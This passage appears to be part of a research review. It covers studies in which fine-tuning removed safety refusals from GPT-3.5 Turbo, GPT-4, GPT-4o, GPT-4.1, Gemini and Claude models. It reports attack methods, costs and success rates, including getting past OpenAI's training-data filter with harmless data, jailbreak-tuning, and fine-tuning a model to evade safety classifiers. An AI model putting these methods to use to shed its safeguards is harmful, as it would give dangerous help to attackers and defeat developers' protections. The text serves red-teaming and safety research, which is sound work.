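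The remedy worked least well for customers who meant no harm. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. The rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 per cent with 1,000, so there was no steady gain after the first 250. But 1,000 examples are only about 2 per cent of the Alpaca file. A larger share might work better, but it would take up more of the training the customer is paying for.

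None of the mixtures restored the original level of safety. Qi and colleagues expected this, because companies train models to refuse with reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as with examples, and the remedy used only examples. They also showed that an attacker who plans for the safety examples can make them less effective. They did not measure how much the added data would harm the customer's own task. It is also unclear why the safety examples partly worked. They could preserve behavior the model would otherwise lose, or counteract a general tendency to comply that it learns in fine-tuning.

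### From lost refusals to a dangerous model

The finding that refusals largely disappeared is solid. The judge and the phrase check both show it, although they work in quite different ways, and Qi and colleagues saw a consistent increase in harmful responses on a public set of harmful prompts as well as on their own.

The researchers also compared the judge's ratings with human ones. Four of them rated 500 answers, 100 at each of the judge's five ratings. All four first rated the same 100 answers and discussed their disagreements, and then each rated another 100 alone. On those 400, their exact ratings agreed only moderately with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). When they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, kappa rose to 0.79.

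The higher figure supports the claim that the judge can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The harmfulness rate counts only answers rated 5, and the human study provides less evidence that the judge can draw this stricter line. The raters were also not independent of the project, and in three of the seven disagreements they discussed, the judge's written reasoning helped them agree. In the judge's favour, the sample contained many more borderline answers than the models normally produced. After training on 100 harmful examples, more than nine in ten answers were rated 5, so uncertainty about the middle of the scale hardly affects that result.

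It is much less certain what the answers could be used for. The 11 categories include malware, physical harm and child abuse, but also political campaigning, adult content and tailored financial advice, which companies may forbid although much of it is legal. The milder categories alone cannot explain the high rate after training on 100 harmful examples. Only 27 answers scored below 5, so even if all 27 concerned malware, physical harm or child abuse, the model would have complied fully with 63 of the 90 instructions in those three categories. The Alpaca result is less clear, because its 105 top-rated answers could in principle come mostly from milder categories. But malware and fraud were among the categories where safeguards weakened most consistently.

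A model can comply fully with a request for malware without producing malware that works. Qi and colleagues argue that the answers were of high quality because the rubric reserves a 5 for answers that fulfil the instruction, but GPT-4 scored the answers only by reading them. Qi and colleagues also read answers themselves and found some of the harm "realistic and practical". Their example is that the model could supply real links to explicit websites, which a search engine can also do. They sensibly withheld almost all of the answers for safety reasons, so readers cannot judge the quality themselves. They call their own assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and leave it to future work with experts in each field to determine how realistic and how large the harm is.

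The evidence on ability is better, though indirect. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model scored 7.46 on MT-Bench, so it remained a capable chatbot. On seven legal tasks, it did better than the original on the three with free-form answers and worse on the four with fixed choices. Training on the file without openly harmful content reduced ability more, to a score of 6.62, about the level of a mid-sized Llama 2 model. An attacker who used that file to avoid a filter would have had a noticeably weaker assistant. These tests cover harmless work, and a model can be good at conversation and legal citations without knowing enough chemistry to help someone make a poison.

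Other researchers who removed refusals at the time were similarly cautious in their claims about the danger. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* (Lermen and Rogers-Smith, 2024) reports cutting the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1 per cent while keeping its general abilities. The paper nevertheless describes "considerable uncertainty about the scope of risks from current models" and bases its concern mainly on future ones.

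Qi and colleagues compare the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo only with the original, not with other help an attacker could find, so the study can't show how much harm the fine-tuning service added. MT-Bench scores allow a rough guess. The model trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46, while the largest Llama 2 chat model, which anyone could download, scored 6.86 before any alteration. In October 2023, an attacker who chose OpenAI's service over Llama 2 got a somewhat better model and didn't need expensive hardware to run it.

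## GPT-4 in late 2023: did a stronger model resist better?

GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model in late 2023, so it seemed reasonable to hope that its safeguards would be stronger too. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, wrote that people might expect the most powerful models to be less susceptible to fine-tuning attacks. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, thought GPT-4 would if anything be harder to attack than other models, since it was among the most capable and best aligned. The opposite guess is also defensible, because a stronger model tends to learn more from a few examples, and answering the request is easy to learn.

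### 340 examples and 59 test prompts

Zhan and colleagues, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, tested GPT-4 in a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, an authorised search for weaknesses. They trained it on 340 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer written by a weaker open-weight model. They randomly set aside 59 prompts from the same pool for testing.

The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 prompts (6.8 per cent), and the fine-tuned model to 56 (94.9 per cent). The original model's four harmful answers were to requests for an article promoting gambling, for tax advice, and for emails promoting a multi-level marketing scheme and payday loans. Zhan and colleagues consider three of these requests ambiguous under OpenAI's terms, so the original model's true rate of harmful answers was probably below 6.8 per cent.

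One author generated the answers and another labelled them without knowing which model had written each. The blinding can't have been complete, because most of the original model's replies were the same recognisable one-sentence refusal. This hardly matters, since nobody would label that refusal harmful. A bigger weakness is that only one person labelled the answers, with no second rater to check them. The test was also small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the fine-tuned model runs from about 86 to 98 per cent, so the main finding holds, but the last digit of "94.9" is meaningless.

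Zhan and colleagues defined success fairly generously. They sorted answers into fully harmful, partially harmful and not harmful, and counted the first two as successes. A partially harmful answer complies with the request but also tries to talk the user out of it.

That distinction is useful in a follow-up experiment, in which they trained GPT-4 on random subsets of the 340 examples. Every subset produced a rate close to 100 per cent, even the smallest, with only about 30 examples. But the model trained on the smallest subset gave more partially harmful answers. A very small file therefore seems to be enough to stop most refusals, and a larger one removes more of the remaining caution.

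Since the test prompts came from the same pool as the training requests, the 94.9 per cent applies to requests that resemble the training file. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 prompts on more complex and potentially more dangerous matters, including theft and malware. The fine-tuned model answered 10 directly and refused 6. The researchers eventually got it to answer those 6 as well, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing them.

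Ten out of 16 is well below 56 out of 59, and the difference is too large to put down to chance, although the researchers picked the 16 prompts by hand and so few can't support a precise rate. The gap suggests that GPT-4 still refused some requests unlike those in the training file. Zhan and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models tend to refuse requests from outside the training distribution. This qualifies the claim that a few examples switch off refusals altogether. However, the remaining refusals offer a provider little protection if users can overcome them with a little more effort.

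### Whether GPT-4 kept its abilities

Fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers could have reduced GPT-4's abilities to that model's level. To check, Zhan and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on five standard benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval contain exam-style questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. They used TruthfulQA only to measure how informative the answers were, because they didn't expect the fine-tuned models to be truthful.

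| Benchmark | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| AGIEval | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 |

Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4's score by 0.7 percentage points on MMLU and by 3 points on WinoGrande, its largest drop. It was still 12 points ahead of the original GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and 27 points ahead on WinoGrande, so an attacker who fine-tuned GPT-4 kept nearly all of the stronger model's advantage. The result also fits the idea that the training changed what the model was willing to do without changing its knowledge, because a training file written by a weaker model could hardly have taught GPT-4 the subject matter.

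Some rows are weaker evidence than others. The rise in informativeness may only reflect fewer refusals, since a refusal gives no information. Both models' GSM8K scores are strikingly low, which raises doubts about how the test was set up, though the comparison before and after training should still be valid. WinoGrande offers two choices, so guessing gives about 0.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores there are weak evidence of what it lost or kept.

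These benchmarks also don't measure the quality of longer answers. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo got somewhat worse at open-ended conversation after training on harmful examples, which multiple-choice questions might not have revealed. Zhan and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers would work. They counted an answer as harmful if an evaluator judged that it gave useful information. This is stricter than testing only for compliance, but it still depends on reading the text.

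### The cost of the job

A training charge is the number of tokens in the file, multiplied by the number of passes and the price per token. The file of 340 examples held 87,743 tokens. Zhan and colleagues don't state how many passes they made, but their totals imply three. They assumed a price of $0.24 per thousand tokens for GPT-4:

87,743 × 3 × $0.24 ÷ 1,000 ≈ $63.17

The paper gives $63.18. Preparing the data adds an estimated $180, of which $135 is for people to write the requests. The total is about $243, which the paper reports as "under $245". The $135 is partly hypothetical, because most of the requests came from a public collection and Zhan and colleagues priced them as if they had paid someone to write them.

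Zhan and colleagues had to guess the price of training GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published one at the time. They multiplied the training price for GPT-3.5 Turbo by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for generating text, and got $0.24 per thousand tokens. They print the GPT-3.5 Turbo price as $0.080 per thousand tokens, which must be a mistake for $0.008, the price in OpenAI's launch post. At $0.080, the same job on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $21, but the paper reports $2.10.

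OpenAI later listed GPT-4 training at $90 per million tokens. At that price the job would have cost about $24, and the total would have been a little over $200. So the estimate was too high, if anything, and an individual could have afforded the attack either way. But most people couldn't get access, because OpenAI admitted customers to GPT-4 fine-tuning only by application.

### A hundred harmless pairs

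In December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues at FAR.AI published their own tests of GPT-4 fine-tuning. They trained the model to spread misinformation, reveal e-mail addresses and insert unwanted links into code, but their experiments on general refusals are the most relevant to whether GPT-4's safeguards were harder to remove. In these experiments, they used 520 harmful requests from the same public collection that Zhan and colleagues used, and a GPT-4 judge adapted from Qi and colleagues rated the answers from 1 to 5.

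Pelrine and colleagues submitted two openly harmful training sets, of 10 and 100 examples, and OpenAI's filter rejected both for GPT-4 but accepted them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By then the filter also blocked the file that Zhan and colleagues had used, because OpenAI had added protections after hearing of their results.

The filter did not block harmless data. Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 100 question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset whose labels marked the answers as safe. The harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 4.36. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that the judge gave its top harmfulness rating, rose from 0.8 to 71.2 per cent, or from about 4 of the 520 answers to about 370.

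Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo in October, barely changed GPT-4's results. The score was 1.13 and the rate 1.3 per cent. This harmless set was ten times as large as the one that caused the damage, so the number of examples can't explain that damage. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was immune to Alpaca, because Qi and colleagues had used about 50 times as many examples from it on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

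Pelrine and colleagues cite a proposal by other researchers that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a model without changing its deeper abilities. Refusal training would then be one wrapper, and fine-tuning on harmless data would replace it with a neutral one. This explains the result with the 100 pairs but not the result with Alpaca, which is also harmless and should have replaced the wrapper equally well.

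Qi and colleagues had left open whether fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training or makes it too helpful. A third training set, 10,000 passages from books that GPT-4 learned to continue, helps to distinguish between the two. The passages contain no instructions, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to comply with them. The harmfulness rate still rose to 34.4 per cent, which looks more like forgetting. The model seems to have forgotten some of its helpfulness as well, because it repeated or evaded the question on most of the other test requests. Training on Alpaca, whose examples do reward compliance, barely changed the rate. On this evidence, forgetting is the better explanation for GPT-4, but three training sets that differ in size, subject and format aren't enough to be sure.

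### Why one model scores 1.13 in one study and 4.33 in another

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness score of 1.13 and a harmfulness rate of 1.8 per cent in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. Pelrine and colleagues report 4.33 and 63.7 per cent for the untuned model. A reader comparing the two papers might think OpenAI had released a far more dangerous version in between.

Most of the difference comes from how the requests were worded. For their main results, Pelrine and colleagues added text to each request that encouraged the model to answer. They also tested the same models without this text, and those results, which are in an appendix, are very different.

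| Model and training data | Score, plain request | Score, encouraging wording | Rate, plain request | Rate, encouraging wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untuned | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4, 1,000 Alpaca examples | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4, 100 harmless pairs | 2.83 | 4.36 | 37.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, untuned | 1.67 | 4.33 | 12.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,000 Alpaca examples | 2.10 | 4.75 | 21.5% | 87.1% |
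| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmless pairs | 3.39 | 4.61 | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 openly harmful examples | 3.77 | 4.84 | 59.4% | 89.6% |

With the plain request, untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 1.67, so the wording accounts for 2.66 of the 3.20-point gap between the two studies. The wording works as a mild prompt jailbreak, to which GPT-3.5 Turbo was very vulnerable and untuned GPT-4 almost entirely resistant. The remaining half a point could come from the test prompts, since Qi and colleagues wrote their own 330, or from differences in the judge's instructions. System prompts may also contribute, since they shifted the untuned model's score in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

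Similar final harmfulness rates can be just as misleading when the starting rates differ. After fine-tuning on 10 openly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent in one study and from 63.7 to 89.6 per cent in the other.

Prompt wording affects the measured effect of fine-tuning, even when researchers compare a model with itself before and after training. In Pelrine and colleagues' data, fine-tuning on the 10 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 0.51 points with the encouraging wording and by 2.10 points without it. With the encouraging wording, the untuned model already scored near the top of the scale, so its score had little room to rise.

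Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this as a general problem with attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. They argue that such rates can be compared only if they stand for quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They wrote about prompt jailbreaks and left out fine-tuning because it needs a different formal set-up, but their examples apply easily to fine-tuning too.

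The number of attempts affects whether a study records a success. If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, a study that tries it once will usually record that the attack failed. A study that tries it 392 times and counts any success, as one did, will record a success 98 per cent of the time. The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge labels 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. If it tends to miss harmful answers from the first model and to label harmless answers from the second as harmful, the measured rates might be 46 and 60 per cent, and the second model will look more dangerous.

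Chouldechova and colleagues also found that a published benchmark included requests a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the provider's policy. Of 10 prompts on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's rules. The gambling article and the payday-loan email in Zhan and colleagues' test may not be clear violations either. Those requests may explain why untuned GPT-4 scored 6.8 per cent on that test and zero on Pelrine and colleagues' plain requests, although both test sets drew on the same public collection.

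For these reasons, it is unwise to compare the 94.9 per cent for GPT-4 with the 91.8 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The GPT-4 figure is based on a person's review of answers to 59 prompts and counts answers with discouraging remarks, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure is based on GPT-4's ratings of answers to 330 prompts and counts only those with the top rating. Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they report only its benchmark scores, so their results don't allow a direct comparison.

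### Strength and resistance

Pelrine and colleagues tested both models with the same prompts and judge. With plain requests, the 100 harmless pairs raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate by 37.3 percentage points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 38.8. GPT-4 was safer both before and after the training, but the increase was about the same for both models. Training on Alpaca raised the rate only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while training on the book passages raised it more for GPT-4 (23.3 points) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (13.5). They could not compare the models on openly harmful data because the filter blocked it for GPT-4.

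So GPT-4's advantage was mostly its behavior before fine-tuning and the stricter filter around it. I would not conclude much more from two models, especially since OpenAI has not published their sizes or the details of their safety training.

 Two models can't establish a trend in any case.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning, using open-weight models because their size could be varied more systematically. The study fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, on data that included a small amount of harmful material. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. On requests that a safe model should refuse, the effect of size was statistically significant after every pass through the data. If the paper's logarithms are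 natural ones, a model ten times as large had an increase about 0.15 greater in its StrongREJECT harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, after five passes.

Google's Gemma 2 was the exception, as its larger versions seemed less vulnerable than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues don't know whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, but they note that the smallest Gemma 2 did worse than other models of its size. The general trend may exist because larger models learn everything from fewer examples, or because their refusal training is easier to undo. One way to find out would be to test whether larger models learn harmless behaviour faster by the same amount.

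About 30 examples were enough to remove GPT-4's refusals, although OpenAI warned customers that GPT-4 might need more work than GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning brought meaningful improvements.

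## Attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude 3 Haiku

Bowen and colleagues' 2024 paper, which measured the effect of model size, also reported an attack on GPT-4o, the first model OpenAI had rated a "medium" risk on its own scale. One of the researchers thought of the attack in a morning and built it in an afternoon. The team called it jailbreak-tuning because it trains a model to be more susceptible to a jailbreak.

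They had tried it on only one closed model, GPT-4o, which might have been unusually vulnerable. Murphy and colleagues at the same institute checked this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025), the broadest test of commercial fine-tuning services so far.

### Nine models on three platforms

Murphy and colleagues attacked the most powerful models that each company let customers fine-tune. They fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's own service, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. To save money, they ran only some of the experiments on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

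The main experiments trained models on 100 harmful examples for three passes. A job cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. That is about 250 times the cost of the ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but most people could still afford it. Attacking GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, took the researchers 10 minutes of work and less than an hour in total.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of prompting, the researchers gave the 60 StrongREJECT prompts to an untuned model with a jailbreak added to the prompt, a model after ordinary training on harmful examples, that same trained model with a jailbreak added to the prompt, and a jailbreak-tuned model. They repeated this with several families of jailbreak so that the result would not depend on one wording.

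The most effective family of attacks raised models from all three companies to StrongREJECT scores of 0.8 or more, close to the top of the scale. Ordinary training on harmful examples had much less effect on some of the models, leaving GPT-4o at about 0.35. Adding a jailbreak prompt after ordinary training produced only part of the effect of jailbreak-tuning.

*Illusory Safety*, an interim report by Murphy and colleagues from February 2025, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly every prompt before fine-tuning. Gemini had the highest score, at 0.06. After jailbreak-tuning, all three models scored above 0.8. The researchers tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and even the test prompt that was refused most often was answered seven times. The models therefore did not consistently refuse any type of request in the benchmark.

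The attack worked less well in a side experiment on GPT-4, which used less harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning on that data hardly affected the model. After three passes, it still refused 95 per cent of the prompts and scored 0.03. Four kinds of jailbreak-tuning cut the refusal rate to between 39 and 68 per cent, but raised the score only to between 0.20 and 0.46. Two of the four led to almost the same refusal rate, 52 and 53 per cent, but their scores were 0.36 and 0.20. This difference in scores comes from the quality of the answers, so fine-tuning can also make a model willing to answer but less useful.

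Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on one harmful dataset. They used a second one in a comparison with an earlier attack and got similar results, but both datasets consist of questions and answers. The study therefore doesn't show how a jailbreak-tuned model would behave as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The researchers also can't fully explain why jailbreak-tuning does so much more damage than ordinary training on harmful examples. In the interim report, they suspected that it concentrates the training on one weak point in the model's safeguards.

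### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

A prompt jailbreak of the same model is free and needs no training job. If it worked equally well, hosted fine-tuning would add little to what an attacker can already do.

Murphy and colleagues tried six strong prompt jailbreaks on the untuned models. They chose four of these, all versions of one persuasion technique, because those had scored highest in StrongREJECT's own tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 with all six, and the other models scored below 0.5. The best jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. Both sets of scores used the same prompts and judge, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one between different studies.

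The comparison is not entirely fair to prompting, however. The inventors of two of the jailbreaks recommend trying each request many times and counting any success, and one of the two jailbreaks depends on this. Murphy and colleagues ran both only once, as they did with everything else. If a prompt has a 40 per cent chance of getting a useful answer and each try is independent, five tries have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one. Murphy and colleagues point out that jailbreak-tuned models might also do better with repeated tries, but a model that already scores above 0.8 has little room to improve, so repetition would probably narrow the gap.

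Repeating a request might help less than the arithmetic implies, because a model may refuse some requests every time. A user who gets five different answers also has to pick the right one, and that is hard for someone who needs the model's help because they lack expertise.

The judge can also score both kinds of attack too highly. Murphy and colleagues describe an automated method that rewrites a request until the model answers it. It sometimes turned a harmful request into a harmless question about a character in a story, and the judge still gave the answer a high score. One fine-tuned version of an open-weight DeepSeek model scored over 0.93, with a refusal rate of only 1.7 per cent. When the researchers read its answers, they saw that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers had become much worse. They discarded that version and reported a lower-scoring one whose answers they had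 checked. A score near the maximum is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities unless someone has also read its answers.

Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to do more damage in jailbreak-tuning, although Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well without fine-tuning. If the pattern holds, a provider that trains its models to resist the strongest known prompts might also make fine-tuning attacks less severe.

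### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still receive a worse answer than the model could have given. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, broke those refusals with eight kinds of attack, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used the model's own safeguards and reworded mathematics problems so that they sounded dangerous. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that an attack destroys:

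jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) ÷ accuracy of the original model

The calculation leaves out refusals, so a high tax means that the answers themselves got worse.

The tax varied widely and had little relation to an attack's success rate. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request imposed a tax of about 91 per cent, which left the model solving roughly 8 problems in 100. The highest tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26 per cent. Another kind of prompt preserved most of the Llama model's accuracy, but in one test it got past the refusals on fewer than a fifth of the biology questions.

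Nikolić and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy. This fits the claim by Murphy and colleagues that fine-tuning gives an attacker better answers than prompting does, but the support is indirect. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned only two open-weight models, and they removed refusals that they had just added. They also trained the models on legitimate answers to the kinds of question in the test, and training on harmful answers could easily reduce accuracy more.

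The evidence on closed models comes from Murphy and colleagues, who tested four OpenAI models on 570 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, 10 from each of its 57 subjects. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse with every kind of fine-tuning. With 570 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the test could miss a small loss. Murphy and colleagues didn't run it on Gemini or Claude. Each answer is a single letter, so the scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can still write long, accurate instructions.

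### A smaller tax on stronger models

Newer research weakens the case that attackers lose much of a model's capability when they jailbreak it with prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, most of them written by experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, which was allowed the longest possible reasoning, lost only 7.7 per cent. The strongest attack, an automated one that also evades Anthropic's classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 per cent.

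Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. In their tests, the tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, as for the smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues measured the highest taxes for methods in which another model rewrites the question. The rewrite may change the question's meaning, no matter how capable the answering model is. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact, sometimes in disguised form, and found that stronger models were better at recovering the disguised question. They also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would, which lowers the measured loss.

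Jailbreaks still reduce performance on difficult work. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.8 per cent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40 per cent on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

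Haiku 4.5 allows a rough comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on one recent closed model. Sel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan-Speak*, a preprint with several authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, fine-tuned it with a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning. They showed that a fine-tuned model can evade even strong text classifiers. Their model kept most of its ability:

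| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, original | Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 93.3% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 79.7% | 75.6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.7% | 62.6% | 5% |

A loss of 3 to 5 per cent is far smaller than the 33.1 per cent that the same model loses on average under prompt jailbreaks. However, the two studies share only one of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond. A sensible attacker would also pick the best jailbreak rather than an average one, and some jailbreaks reduce Haiku 4.5's performance very little. Fine-tuning still looks like the more dependable way to preserve the abilities of a model of this size. For a model as strong as Opus 4.6, prompt jailbreaks reduce accuracy so little that fine-tuning could offer a much smaller advantage, at least on questions with short answers.

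Sel and colleagues also come closer than the other studies to testing the quality of harmful answers. They used expert-level questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, in which outsiders earn rewards for defeating its safeguards. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 per cent using a rubric for completeness, accuracy and practical usefulness. The fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 averaged 85.2 per cent, against 89.4 per cent for a version that had never had safety training. By this measure the attack recovered nearly all of the help the model could give, as expected from the "evil twin" argument. The rubric assesses only text, so a high score does not prove that a novice could follow the answer successfully.

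Murphy and colleagues report near-maximum scores on StrongREJECT, which doesn't measure whether answers are correct. The scores therefore show only that models from three companies stopped refusing and gave specific answers.

### Whether newer models are easier to attack

Murphy and colleagues report that more recent models appeared more vulnerable in several cases. In the clearest example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible to jailbreak-tuning than 1.5 Flash. Because Google did not filter the training data on Vertex AI, the researchers could also test both models with a far larger dose of harmful examples. This raised 1.5 Flash's score by around 0.5 and 2.0 Flash's by only 0.1 to 0.2, probably because the newer model was already close to the maximum after the small dose.

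One possible explanation for this result is that more capable models learn faster from a few examples, as Bowen and colleagues found for larger open-weight models. Another is that the newer Gemini had weaker safety training. Comparing only two models can't distinguish between these explanations.

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, tested three generations of OpenAI models in October 2025. They trained each one on 10 harmless question-and-answer pairs and on all of Alpaca's everyday instructions. They also used a modified version of the 10-example file that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, which has no openly harmful content. GPT-4.1 mini then rated the models' answers to a public collection of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated above 3, a looser standard than the harmfulness rate.

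| Model | 10 harmless pairs | Modified 2023 file | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.3% | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.1% | 19.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 11.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.4% | 17.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 16.2% | 38.1% |

The 10 harmless pairs worked about equally well on every model. The 2023 file worked much less well on the newer models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models are harder to shift into an obedient role. By contrast, another attack, which requires a model to learn more, succeeded on 62.1 per cent of requests with GPT-4o and 72.1 per cent with GPT-4.1, but on fewer than 3 per cent with the other three. Whether newer models are more vulnerable therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker can choose the one that works.

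After training on the whole Alpaca collection, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to nearly four requests in ten, about as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small effect that Pelrine and colleagues saw on GPT-4 was therefore probably due to the size of their Alpaca file. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on a large set of everyday instructions could badly weaken its refusals without intending to. Qi and colleagues had warned of this problem two years earlier.

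*No, of Course I Can!* (February 2025) describes a different, less thorough attack on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which used 1,000 training examples and cost about $85. It reports success rates of 57 per cent for GPT-4o and 72 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku on a standard set of harmful requests, of which the original Haiku had answered 1.3 per cent. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty, so it evidently regarded the result as a vulnerability. The rates are well below the near-maximum scores from jailbreak-tuning, but the studies used different requests and judges, and the researchers in this one made only a single training pass because of the expense.

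### Reinforcement learning and the models nobody outside could test

All of these attacks on OpenAI's models used supervised fine-tuning, and none of the studies tested the reinforcement fine-tuning that OpenAI offered for o4-mini. Results from Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can also remove refusals. Haiku 4.5 reached around 55 to 65 per cent on the weapons questions with supervised training alone, and 85.2 per cent with reinforcement learning added.

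The other result comes from OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports that reinforcement learning brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, close to zero on unsafe prompts. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, and the researchers needed only mild adjustments to the training settings. They fully controlled the weights and the training procedure, while a customer of the hosted service has to work within OpenAI's settings and get past its checks. The result shows that the technique works, but not that a customer could have used it on o4-mini.

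There are no outside results for the strongest closed models. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum in April 2026, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), confirmed that the public documentation listed no GPT-5 model for fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning covers models only up to GPT-4.1, so customers can't use self-serve fine-tuning on the GPT-6 models either. Outside researchers therefore couldn't test whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards of GPT-5 or GPT-6.

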